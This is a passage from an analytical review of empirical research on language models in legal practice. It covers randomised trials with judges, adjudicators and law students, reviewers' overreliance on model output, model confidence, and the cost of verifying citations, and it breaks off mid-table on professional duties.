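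Arbel and Hoffman designed their experiment partly to answer the critics, who had argued that legal meaning has no accessible ground truth against which to test a model. A hidden contract term does provide one, so the reply succeeds on the question of what the parties wrote. But a judge can't use a hidden term to find out whether the public would call installing a trampoline "landscaping". The closest thing to a ground truth for that question is a survey of the public, and the models in the insurance study did not match one well. The models may have learned more from what people write about words, in dictionaries and online discussions, than from how people use them.

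Pruss and Allen (2025) would object even if a model matched public opinion perfectly. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, they argue that deciding what a legal term means always involves value choices, and that the public has never authorised a court to settle those choices by crowdsourcing. In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they say that the method replaces the judge's decision about the law with other people's "aggregated subjective judgments", including their biases.

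This objection applies equally to a judge who just follows a survey. It is weaker against Newsom's approach, because he used the models' answers as one source among several and made the decision himself. But he still had to choose the question. Asking what "landscaping" means invites a general definition, while asking whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping invites the model to judge the specific case. If a judge reports only the answer, the parties can't see which question was asked.

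### What consistency is worth

Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions varied little, while Purushothama and colleagues found that they could change sharply with the wording. Both findings can be true, because a court that always uses the same wording may get the same answer every time, even though a different wording might have produced the opposite answer just as consistently.

Consistency is most valuable when the law gives a definite answer and the cases are alike. Two people with the same injuries from the same kind of accident should not receive different compensation because they had different judges, but the 52% figure implies that they do. If a model applies a fixed rule the same way each time, a lawyer who confirms its answer in one case also gains evidence about its answers in the others. Anyone who finds a mistake can also trace it to every case it affected.

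Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit, and every claim depends on the same disputed line in a regulation. If judges decide the claims separately and each decision has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 people will get the wrong result. If a perfectly consistent model decides all the claims and has a 10% chance of misreading the line, the expected number of wrong results is still 100, but the model will get either none of the claims wrong or all 1,000. The danger is that nobody will notice if the model misreads the line.

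Conflicting decisions also help expose errors. If some judges grant the benefit and others refuse it, the losing claimants have an argument for appeal, and a higher court has a reason to settle the question. If a model wrongly refused everyone, there would be no conflicting decisions to expose the error.

For the same reason, asking a model the same question again does not provide a second opinion. If three judges each have a 70% chance of being right and make their errors independently, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. A perfectly consistent model with the same accuracy will still be right only 70% of the time, even if it is asked three times. Three different models may also overlook the same things, as the models that graded human rights cases may have done. Arbel and Hoffman found that differently trained models kept giving the same answers, but this agreement is reassuring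 only when someone can check that the answers are right.

Consistency is weakest as a reason to rely on a model when the law allows more than one answer. A model that always favoured the parent who stays near the child's school would turn one acceptable view into a general policy that no one had argued for, and it would be no more correct than judges who disagreed. Posner made a similar point about close calls at the end of his lecture: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

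A lawyer or judge can learn more about a model's reliability by changing the input than by asking the same question again. Reordering the evidence or rewording the question without changing its meaning should leave the answer unchanged. Changing a fact on which the rule depends, such as where the accident happened, should change the answer. A model that fails these checks is not safe to rely on for that question. Someone also has to read the rule, because a model could pass and still have the law wrong.

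## Do lawyers and judges work better with a model's help?

Lawyers and judges who use a model usually still do part of the work themselves, so a test of the model alone can't show whether they work better with it. Researchers can find out with a randomised trial, in which they give the tool to people chosen at random and compare them with a control group that works without it. Most such trials in law have used students, but the largest took place in working courts.

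### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial with 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, and its trial courts had about 1.9 million pending cases in 2024. Working with the national judicial academy, the researchers built an assistant called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which newer models have since superseded. It used retrieval-augmented generation with about 129,000 court opinions and statutes, and footnotes linked to the retrieved passages so that judges could check its answers.

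The researchers divided the judges into three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it in their work.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology.
- 182 judges, the control group, received only the general course.

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with the tool, and learned to check its output against the sources. After 40 weeks, judges who took this course had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Judges who had the tool but took only the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. A court that buys licences without teaching its judges to use the tool may therefore get little for its money.

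Mehmood and colleagues also had a model sort the judges' conversations by task. On average, about 40% of a judge's conversations were general legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. Improving existing text made up 17%, writing new text 15% and finding authorities 12%. The targeted course moved judges toward improving text and summarising, and away from general legal questions, which the lecturers had warned were especially likely to produce hallucinations.

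The researchers conclude that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker, which is true of most conversations. In about 18% of them, however, judges asked the model to do something substantial, such as choose the outcome or supply the reasoning. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

### What the 6.3% measures

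Districts resolved more cases if more of their judges had received both JudgeGPT and the targeted course. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district at the median, where about 20% of judges had received both, resolved an extra 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total of about 29,200.

Pakistan publishes these totals by district, not by judge, so the researchers could not compare treated and control judges directly. Instead, they calculated the share of each district's judges who were in the first wave of 487, which began the targeted course in March 2024, and tested whether resolved cases rose more in 2024 in districts where that share was higher. This comparison did not use the control group, because its course started in February 2025 and the published figures ended with 2024. The estimate can't separate the tool's effect from the course's.

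The researchers randomized which volunteers went first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. A district with an energetic senior judge might have had more volunteers and also cleared its cases faster. The researchers found no significant differences beforehand between districts with high and low shares, which is reassuring but does not rule this out. They also added the district analysis after registering their plan for the trial, which gave them more freedom in choosing how to do it.

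The effect is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges in an average district produced the whole 6.3% increase, those judges must have resolved nearly a third more cases on average. Yet judges who took the targeted course sent the tool only about five prompts a week, while judges in the trial typically reported deciding more than 100 cases a month. A few well-chosen prompts may have saved a lot of time, or judges may have taught colleagues what they learned. But part of the increase may have other causes.

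Another reason for caution is that the official national total of resolved cases rose from 1.8 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. The analysis removes changes that affected every district equally, but a rise concentrated in districts with many volunteers would look like an effect of JudgeGPT even if something else caused it. The paper's summary statistics also list the share of treated judges as averaging 1.68, with a maximum of 48, although no share can exceed 1. This may be only a labelling mistake, but if the researchers used those values in the main analysis, the 6.3% figure is wrong.

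### What appeals and written opinions can show

Judges can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals. Districts averaged about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and the rate was slightly lower where more judges had the tool and the targeted course. At median exposure the difference was less than 1%, and it did not hold up in all of the stricter statistical tests.

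The absence of a sharp rise in appeals is mildly reassuring. But an appeal shows that the losing party was willing and able to continue the case, not that the judge was wrong. A tenant may be unable to afford to appeal a wrong ruling, and well-written reasons may persuade someone to drop an appeal they would have won. The share of appeals that succeed would be more informative, but Pakistan's courts may take years to decide enough of them.

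The mix of cases also affects the appeal rate. The average district recorded about 460 civil appeals a year but only ten criminal ones, even though it resolved more criminal cases than civil ones. (These figures include only appeals within the district courts, not those to the High Courts.) In a separate analysis, the researchers found a larger increase in resolved criminal cases than in civil ones. Because extra criminal cases add to the total of resolved cases but add almost nothing to the count of appeals, they would lower the appeal rate even if the quality of decisions stayed the same or got somewhat worse.

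The evidence on writing comes from opinions that judges submitted as coursework, and the quality comparison covers only 259 judges. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the trial began. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and the targeted course, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who read 90 of the pairs agreed with the model's ratings about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

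The quality estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be zero. Even a clear improvement would be weak evidence that the decisions were right, because the model and the lawyers read only the opinions, not the case records. According to an appendix to the paper, access without targeted training may reduce the quality of opinions. The reported results don't support this, because the estimate for the group given access without that training is positive, though too imprecise to be strong evidence of a benefit.

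### A tool that beat the records but not the control group

In Colorado, officials called adjudicators decide whether people who have left a job qualify for unemployment benefits. If the worker and the employer give different accounts, or leave something out, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help write these questions. It used a small version of Meta's 2024 model LLaMA-3, which could run inside the agency's secure system, and they trained it on questions from some of the agency's most experienced adjudicators. The tool suggested topics, the adjudicator chose some or added others, and the tool drafted questions for the adjudicator to edit.

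Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 real claims from the agency's files. They worked with it one week and without it the next, so the researchers could compare each person's aided and unaided work. Quality reviewers then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim without knowing how either was written.

The tool did well on the measures that buyers often see. All eight adjudicators rated it useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions in 54% of comparisons and the questions the agency had originally sent in 31%.

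But the tool did not help the adjudicators in the trial. It saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could easily be chance, and reviewers saw no clear difference in quality between aided and unaided work. On harder claims, the time adjudicators spent editing the drafts cancelled out the time saved in writing them. The aided questionnaires were also slightly longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, which made more work for the people answering them.

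The two sets of results are compatible because the adjudicators also beat the original questionnaires when they worked without the tool. Reviewers preferred the adjudicators' unaided questionnaires in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The eight adjudicators may have been more skilled than the average author of the originals. They had no backlog to clear, and the study's software set out the facts of each claim in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew that researchers were studying them.

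If the agency had compared the new work only with its old files, it would probably have credited the model with an improvement its staff could make on their own. A law firm makes the same mistake if it gives a new tool to a few keen volunteers, frees them from their usual deadlines and compares their memos with last year's. The memos may well be better, but the firm can't tell whether the tool, the volunteers or the extra time improved them.

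Old records can be a useful comparison when they reflect the conditions a tool would face. During a surge in claims, the alternative to a model may be a new recruit with ten minutes per file. Magesh and colleagues think their model would probably help in that situation. This is plausible, but they did not test the tool on new recruits or under time pressure. Their comparison between the model and the old records also used only 90 pairs of questionnaires, and a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance about one time in ten.

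Control groups sometimes use AI too. In Pakistan, 55% of the control judges who answered a later survey said they used some generative AI in their judicial work at least once a week. A comparison with those judges shows what JudgeGPT adds to the tools judges can already get themselves, so it probably understates the effect of using AI at all.

### Law students, from GPT-4 to newer tools

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports what it describes as the first randomised trial of how a language model's help affects people's legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, sixty students at the University of Minnesota had several hours of training and then each did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer, some with GPT-4 and some without. Graders marked the work on a 4.0 scale without knowing who had used the model.

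| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 | Change in time with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

GPT-4 made the students faster at every task but hardly changed the quality of their work. The Colorado tool saved no time, perhaps because its task was so short. A model can produce a contract's standard clauses much faster than a student can type them, but an adjudicator who needs four good questions has little to type.

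The kind of help also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students complaints to read and assess. Each student saw AI-highlighted passages, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by about 30% with no measured loss of quality, while the summary made no difference. Students who had both were faster than those with no help, but slower than those with highlighting alone. Two of the four authors worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research software. The result still suggests that a tool can save time by directing readers to the right part of a document instead of replacing the document with a summary.

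Newer models improved quality as well as speed. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview works through a problem in steps before it answers, and Vincent AI is a legal research product that uses retrieval. The trial had 127 students from two law schools, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, which covered an early version of the study. Each student did six tasks, two with each tool and two with neither.

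LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), drawing on the same early version, reported that the tools improved the quality of the work in four of the six tasks. In the published version, Schwarcz and colleagues report that productivity, or output for the time spent, rose by 50% to 130% in five tasks. The tools did especially well on complex work, such as writing a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations in students' work.

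Schwarcz and colleagues received funding from two law firms and the two law schools, and the tools' makers provided the tools for free. The study did not test GPT-4 alongside the newer tools, so measuring the improvement since the 2023 trial means comparing different students doing mostly different tasks. Better models are the most likely explanation, but easier tasks or a stricter grading scale in the earlier trial could account for part of the improvement.

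### Does early help weaken later reasoning?

A student who lets a model do the reading may produce a good first memo and then struggle when the model is gone. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz tested this in a 2026 trial with about 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes the four stages:

1. The students wrote a memo that drew together the law from a packet of materials. Only one group had AI.
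2. They answered multiple-choice questions about the materials, without AI.
3. They wrote a second memo applying the law to a client's problem, again without AI.
4. They revised the second memo, and everyone had AI.

Students with AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better and finished them faster, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, a summary by the researchers' own law school. They also did better on later work, when nobody had AI. The researchers suggest that the early help gave these students a firmer grasp of the law that carried over.

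This is good evidence against the claim that using a model for the first stage of a task leaves people unable to do the next. It does not settle Webb's longer-term worry that junior lawyers will lose the routine work through which they acquire judgment. A student who uses a model for one memo can still draw on years of unaided training, which someone who has used a model for every memo since the first week of law school may lack. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to test this.

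At the revision stage, students with weaker memos tended to improve them with AI, while some with stronger memos made them worse. When a model rewrites a careful argument, it may remove the qualification that made the argument correct. Schwarcz told Law360 that tiredness and time pressure may also have played a part, and advised lawyers to limit their use of AI in those conditions.

Part of this pattern could arise without any effect from AI, through regression to the mean. A grade depends partly on luck, such as whether the grader likes the student's approach. Many of the memos with the highest first grades will have benefited from good luck, so they will tend to score lower the second time even if the students change nothing. The lowest-graded memos will likewise tend to score higher. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much change to expect anyway, but everyone in this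 trial had AI for the revision. A lawyer with a strong draft still has good reason to ask the model for comments and decide which to accept, because this takes little effort and keeps the original argument intact.

### Which tasks, and for whom?

The evidence of gains is strongest for law students drafting whole documents from supplied materials. Three trials at Minnesota, one run jointly with Michigan, found such gains, and the newer tools improved quality more. The evidence for experienced professionals is weaker. The Colorado adjudicators showed no measurable gain on average, and the increase in resolved cases in Pakistan depends on the district comparison. None of these trials gave practising lawyers a tool to use on live client matters.

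Less skilled people seem to gain the most. In the 2023 trial, Choi and colleagues judged each student's skill from the tasks the student did without AI. Where GPT-4 improved quality, it helped the weaker students most. This evidence is stronger than the revision result because the researchers used separate pieces of work to identify the weaker students and to measure their improvement.

The Colorado results weakly suggest the same thing. Two adjudicators said that the tool often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred these two adjudicators' aided work to unaided work on the same claims, and a gap in quality between them and their colleagues disappeared when they had the tool. Magesh and colleagues suggest that such tools could make decisions more consistent across adjudicators. That would matter to claimants, whose benefits should not depend on which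 adjudicator decides their claim, but two adjudicators are far too few to establish that the tools have this effect.

For a law firm, this suggests that a tool may help a new associate with a first draft more than it helps a partner. But it may still be unsafe for the associate to use the tool alone, because the people who gain most from a model's draft may be the least able to spot its mistakes.

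Users don't always judge these gains accurately. The students in the 2023 trial correctly identified the tasks on which GPT-4 had helped them most, but in Colorado, half the adjudicators thought the tool saved them time, although the average saving was only four seconds. A firm can easily measure the time saved by timing the same people on similar work with and without the tool.

All the tools in these trials date from 2024 or earlier, except any newer ones that students may have used in the 2026 trial. Current models might produce larger gains, and people might add less to their output. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2025), an earlier study of law exams, found that GPT-4 with the best prompts outscored the average student who had access to AI. In Colorado, by contrast, reviewers preferred questions that adjudicators had edited over the model's unedited ones. Researchers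 therefore need to test separately, for each task and each new model, whether a person improves on the model's output.

### Wrong outcomes for the parties

None of these trials measured how often someone wrongly lost a case, a benefit or their liberty. Nobody's rights depended on the students' memos. The Colorado researchers assessed the questions that adjudicators asked, not the decisions that followed, and the Pakistani figures show how many cases were resolved and how many were appealed.

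The trial could miss a serious harm. Suppose an average Pakistani district resolves 29,200 cases a year and gets 1,460 of them (5%) wrong. If a tool increased the number resolved by 6.3% but also raised the error rate to 6%, the district would make about 1,860 wrong decisions a year. Most of the extra 400 might never lead to an appeal. The tool could instead reduce the error rate by giving judges more time for difficult cases, and the trial would miss that too. Faster decisions also benefit people who would otherwise wait years, so a small rise in errors would not necessarily make the tool bad, but a court would have to measure both speed and errors to weigh them.

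Experienced reviewers could measure errors by re-examining a random sample of decisions without knowing which ones involved the tool. Unemployment agencies are well placed to do this because federal and state quality teams already audit a random sample of decisions every quarter. This method would work best where the law gives a definite answer, which it does not in the custody dispute between two fit parents.

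It would also take a lot of work. Researchers would need to audit about 8,000 decisions made with the tool and another 8,000 made without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need still more if some judges make many more errors than others. A trial with a few hundred cases could detect a very large rise in errors, but not one this small.

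## How well do people catch a model's errors, and what does checking cost?

An audit finds errors after they have harmed the parties. A lawyer or judge who reviews a model's output can catch them earlier, but only if the reviewer notices a problem and has time to investigate it.

### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Readers often judge unfamiliar writing partly by its form. A junior lawyer who doesn't understand a question usually shows it in the memo, perhaps through vague phrasing or an incomplete citation, but a model writes wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues that this confident tone makes it hard for users to stay sceptical. The paper gives the example of a Turkish enforcement office that preferred ChatGPT's rent calculation to undisputed documents, but its only source for this is a LinkedIn post.

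Lawyers also have good reason to trust anything that looks like a citation, because in their long experience a Westlaw search may return a useless case but almost never an imaginary one. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) notes that lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly said they either did not know a chatbot could invent cases or had thought of it as a similar kind of database.

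A false claim about the law can be more persuasive with a real citation than with a fake one, because a quick search will confirm that the case exists. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of asking a Westlaw or Lexis AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real decision as allowing the defence under certain conditions, when the decision doesn't say that.

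To find this out, the reviewer has to read the case, and reviewers are often short of time. Liu and colleagues list three US cases from 2025 and 2026 in which lawyers gave lack of time as a reason for not checking citations carefully. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so reviewers have more to check.

The order of work matters too. A judge who reads a model's draft refusing an extension before opening the file may look for reasons to depart from the draft instead of asking what the right answer is. Psychologists call this pull toward a starting point anchoring. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, a column published by Thomson Reuters, argues that an AI draft is an especially seductive anchor because it looks just like a lawyer's work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a summary of research on how people use automated advice, reports that asking people to decide before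 they see the AI's recommendation reduces overreliance.

The same summary reports that a model's explanations can increase overreliance. They reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can check a claim in seconds if the model gives a quotation with a link to its page, but a paragraph of reasoning gives them more fluent text to believe.

### A trial with debt cases from Los Angeles

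If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment. This judgment gives the creditor a win without a trial and may allow it to take money from the person's wages. Only 6% of defendants in debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County respond, so in most cases nobody but the court will notice a defective claim. The court receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements.

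Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the court's judges and attorneys to see whether a language model could help. They first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts. In 4% of cases, a major defect, such as a claim filed too late, should have prevented judgment. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and in 32% the creditor should have corrected its papers first. Three trained research assistants assessed each file separately, and each spent about 14 minutes per file, much longer than the court's own review took.

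The researchers then built a tool called the Default Assistant on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. It handles each requirement in four steps:

1. Software turns the case file, which averages 55 pages, into searchable text and retrieves the pages most relevant to the requirement.
2. The model picks out quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. The software looks for each of these in the original file and discards any it can't find.
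4. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, citing the remaining quotations and tables.

The reviewer can open each citation to see the original page, usually with the passage highlighted. For example, they see the date of the last payment and the sentence in the complaint that gives it. The third step stops the tool from showing invented quotations, but the model can still misread a real one.

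After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without the tool, as randomly assigned. Both groups worked through the same checklist and had up to ten minutes per case. Average accuracy across seven requirements was about 88% without the tool and 94% with it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. Students with the tool were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half per case. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

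The tool saved the most time when students had to search many pages for one fact. It also reduced errors about the charge-off balance (the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt) by 62%. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can find it.

An average gain in accuracy does not show who benefits. The table separates the defects by their consequences for the judgment.

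| What the defect should have led to | Defective files caught without tool | Defective files caught with tool | Sound files wrongly rejected without tool | Sound files wrongly rejected with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 18% | 9% |
| A smaller judgment | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 7% | 9% |
| Corrected papers | 38 of 44 | 39 of 44 | 31% | 18% |

Students with the tool were much better at spotting excessive claims, but they caught only one more of the files that should have led to no judgment. Across the seven requirements, they made about 75 fewer errors than the other group, and about nine-tenths of the reduction was in false alarms. Avoiding false alarms saves work for creditors and the court, but it does not help a defendant whose creditor sued too late.

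Students with the tool sometimes overrelied on it, accepting wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right. Worledge and colleagues report that these students still caught most of the tool's mistakes, yet were only about one percentage point more accurate than the tool alone. Both results can be true only if the students also rejected many correct recommendations. The paper's rounded figures imply that such rejections caused at least a third of the remaining errors. Sterner warnings against overreliance could therefore make a court's reviewers less accurate.

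The trial may understate how much the tool would help the court, because the students without it had a checklist and more time than court staff do. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. But staff with only four minutes might accept recommendations without opening the evidence, especially after months of finding the tool mostly right. A year-long study that Worledge and colleagues plan to run in the court could test this. Sixty-six students reviewing 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, but the analysis uses 408, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

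### Can a model's confidence show what to check?

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) provides evidence against trying to save time by checking only the answers that a model seems unsure about. In early 2026, the researchers gave 60 problems in Indian contract law to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp. They asked each system to give a verdict, cite a statute and rate its own confidence from 1 to 10.

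| System | Wrong verdicts out of 60 | Wrong verdicts with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

A lawyer who checked only answers rated below 9 would have missed all of Meta AI's errors and more than half of the other two systems' errors. All three systems did worst on ten problems about specific performance (a court order to carry out a contract) and related remedies. India changed this area of law in 2018. In one problem, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, but the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice.

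John and colleagues prompted the systems to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, and they acknowledge that this may have raised the systems' confidence. A lawyer who asked for doubts and counterarguments might get more useful warnings. But people commonly ask chatbots for a definite answer, so the result is still relevant.

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. About 79% said they had come across a fake AI-generated citation. Those who had done so several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The researchers suggest that students learn to check after encountering fakes. It could equally be that students who check more find more fakes, and that some who reported none had missed them. The survey didn't test whether students could spot a wrong answer, so the question in the paper's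 title, whether students know when AI is wrong, remains open. The results do suggest that the threat of punishment is not enough to make people check. Nearly 82% knew that citing invented cases could lead to contempt proceedings, but more than half said they checked AI output only sometimes.

People without legal training may check even less. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who sought legal advice from AI, found that most did not mention checking the advice before acting on it. Some may have checked without saying so.

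### When judges overrule the machine

Judges do not always defer to automated advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from a field experiment on bail in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, is much older in design than a language model. It uses a fixed formula to turn a person's age and criminal history into risk scores, and a second formula to turn those scores into a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly selected subset of the 1,891 cases.

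The researchers counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail only from people who would otherwise have missed court or committed a new offence. They could not calculate the error rate itself, because nobody can observe what a person would have done under a different decision. But the assignment was random, so both sets of cases should contain about the same share of people who would have missed court or committed a new offence if released without cash bail. The researchers could therefore estimate whether seeing the recommendation changed the error rate.

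Seeing the tool's recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 25% when the judge had, so the tool had some influence. On its own, the tool would have done worse than the judge, requiring cash bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Llama 3, a 2024 language model, was too harsh in the same way when given the same information. Following either more closely would probably have made the judge's decisions worse.

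In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider research on risk tools, most of it American, and found that the tools had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often overrule these tools, and there is little evidence about when doing so improves their decisions. Most of the tools rely on older statistical methods.

These findings are weak evidence that judges would resist a language model. A risk score is a number, and a judge who disagrees with it can simply decide otherwise. A language model can draft the decision and a full set of reasons, so a judge who disagrees has to write a new draft, which gives a tired judge a reason to agree.

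### What checking costs

Checking uses up some of the time that a model saves. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that as AI makes lawyers more efficient, they have a correspondingly greater duty to check its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible. In a blog post named after the paradox, Austin (2026) gives the idea as an equation:

**Net value = efficiency gains − verification costs**

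Yuvaraj's argument rests partly on the fact that models have no direct contact with reality and do not show how they reach an answer, and partly on lawyers' duties to be honest and not mislead the court. Law Journal Newsletters (2026), discussing the paper, describes the burden of checking as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

Suppose a model saves a lawyer 240 minutes in drafting a brief that cites 20 authorities. If each authority takes 10 minutes to check, the lawyer spends 200 minutes checking and saves 40 minutes overall. At 12 minutes each, the saving disappears. In a murder appeal, the lawyer might read every decision in full and follow up the later cases that discuss it. At 15 minutes each, the work would take an hour longer than without the model. These figures exclude the search for authorities the model omitted, which could easily take more than 40 minutes.

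*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, replies that there is no paradox because lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. This is a good objection to the calculation above, which treats all 200 minutes of checking as extra work caused by the model. A lawyer writing unaided would also have to read the cases. If that would have taken six minutes per authority, the model adds only four minutes each, or 80 in total, and the net saving rises to 160 minutes. However, this holds only if the 240 minutes saved is writing time alone. If it already includes the reading that the model spared the lawyer, deducting that reading from the checking time would count it twice.

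According to the critique, tasks also differ, and Yuvaraj gives only a paragraph to lawyers who never appear in court. A lawyer who wants a first draft of a routine client letter may have no citations to check. Yuvaraj also offers no new data, which is a serious gap because the net saving depends on how many minutes people actually spend. The Los Angeles trial measured a 25.9% time saving, which already allows for whatever checking the students did. Checking was quick there because the tool took them to the right page, so the paradox is not universal, but the trial doesn't show that checking is as quick in legal research.

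Slaw is less convincing when it blames the problem on lawyers who use general chatbots for research. A reader with more than 30 years in practice commented on the article that many lawyers do use them, and that invented cases take especially long to check. But specialised tools also make mistakes. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* describes U.S. v. Farris, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

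People make mistakes too. When Liu and colleagues ran their automated citation checker on appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, it found more than ten citation errors that the human authors had missed. It is therefore fairer to compare a brief written with a model to an ordinary human brief than to an error-free one.

According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj thinks automated checking doesn't remove the verification work behind the paradox, because the checking system may have the same weaknesses as the model. The evidence so far mostly supports this. Liu and colleagues' checker raised many false alarms, which a person would still have to investigate. When run on GPT-5, a 2025 model, it also missed about 16% of the planted errors and took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, though a typical excerpt had only two citations. A newer checker could be much better, and even a mediocre one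 can help by finding errors that a tired reader would miss. Yuvaraj's claim is most plausible for court papers that rely heavily on citations, and much less plausible for work a lawyer can check at a glance.

### The errors that get through

The equation leaves out the harm done by errors that the reviewer misses. Suppose 5% of a model's citations are wrong in some way and the reviewer misses a fifth of the wrong ones. Each citation then has a 1% chance of being wrong and getting through (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01). If the errors are independent, the chance that a brief with 20 citations still contains at least one is:

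**1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%**

Without any checking, about 64% of briefs would contain at least one wrong citation (1 − 0.95²⁰), so the review is worth doing. But even with review, a firm that filed 100 such briefs a year would send about 18 to court with an error. To reduce that share to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch 99% of the wrong citations. These figures would be lower if errors clustered in certain briefs.

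The assumption that reviewers miss a fifth of the errors is in line with the Los Angeles trial, where students missed about 25% of the unmet requirements without the tool and about 16% with it. However, the students were looking for defects in debt files, not legal citations, and they were less experienced than court staff. Most reviewers would probably miss a smaller share of invented cases and a larger share of real cases that do not support the claim.

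If a second reviewer also missed a fifth of the errors, independently of the first, only about 4% of briefs would still contain one. In practice, a second reviewer would help, but by less than this, because both may accept the same plausible summary of a real case, or each may check less carefully because they know about the other.

The person who saves time by using a model is not always the one who has to check its output. *AI Debt*, an article on generative AI, argues that organisations should measure the effect on everyone involved in the work, not just the user's time savings. Suppose the lawyer in the example skips the checking and keeps the full 240 minutes. At an error rate of 5%, one of the brief's 20 citations will be wrong on average. The opposing lawyer doesn't know which one and may have to spend 200 minutes checking them all, at the opposing client's expense.

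## What must a lawyer check before relying on a model?

Professional rules require the lawyer who uses a model to check its output, although some courts now expect the opposing lawyer to check it too. Each US state adopts its own rules of professional conduct, usually based on a template written by the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation. The ABA explained how those rules apply to AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). Several states have since issued their own opinions, including the Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 202505* (2025). These opinions are only advice, but a lawyer who breaks the underlying rules can be disciplined.

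### What the existing duties require

Neither opinion bans AI tools or creates a new duty. The Washington State Bar Association illustrates the existing duties with hypothetical lawyers who fail to meet them.

| Duty | What the lawyer has to do | Who falls short |
|---|---|---|
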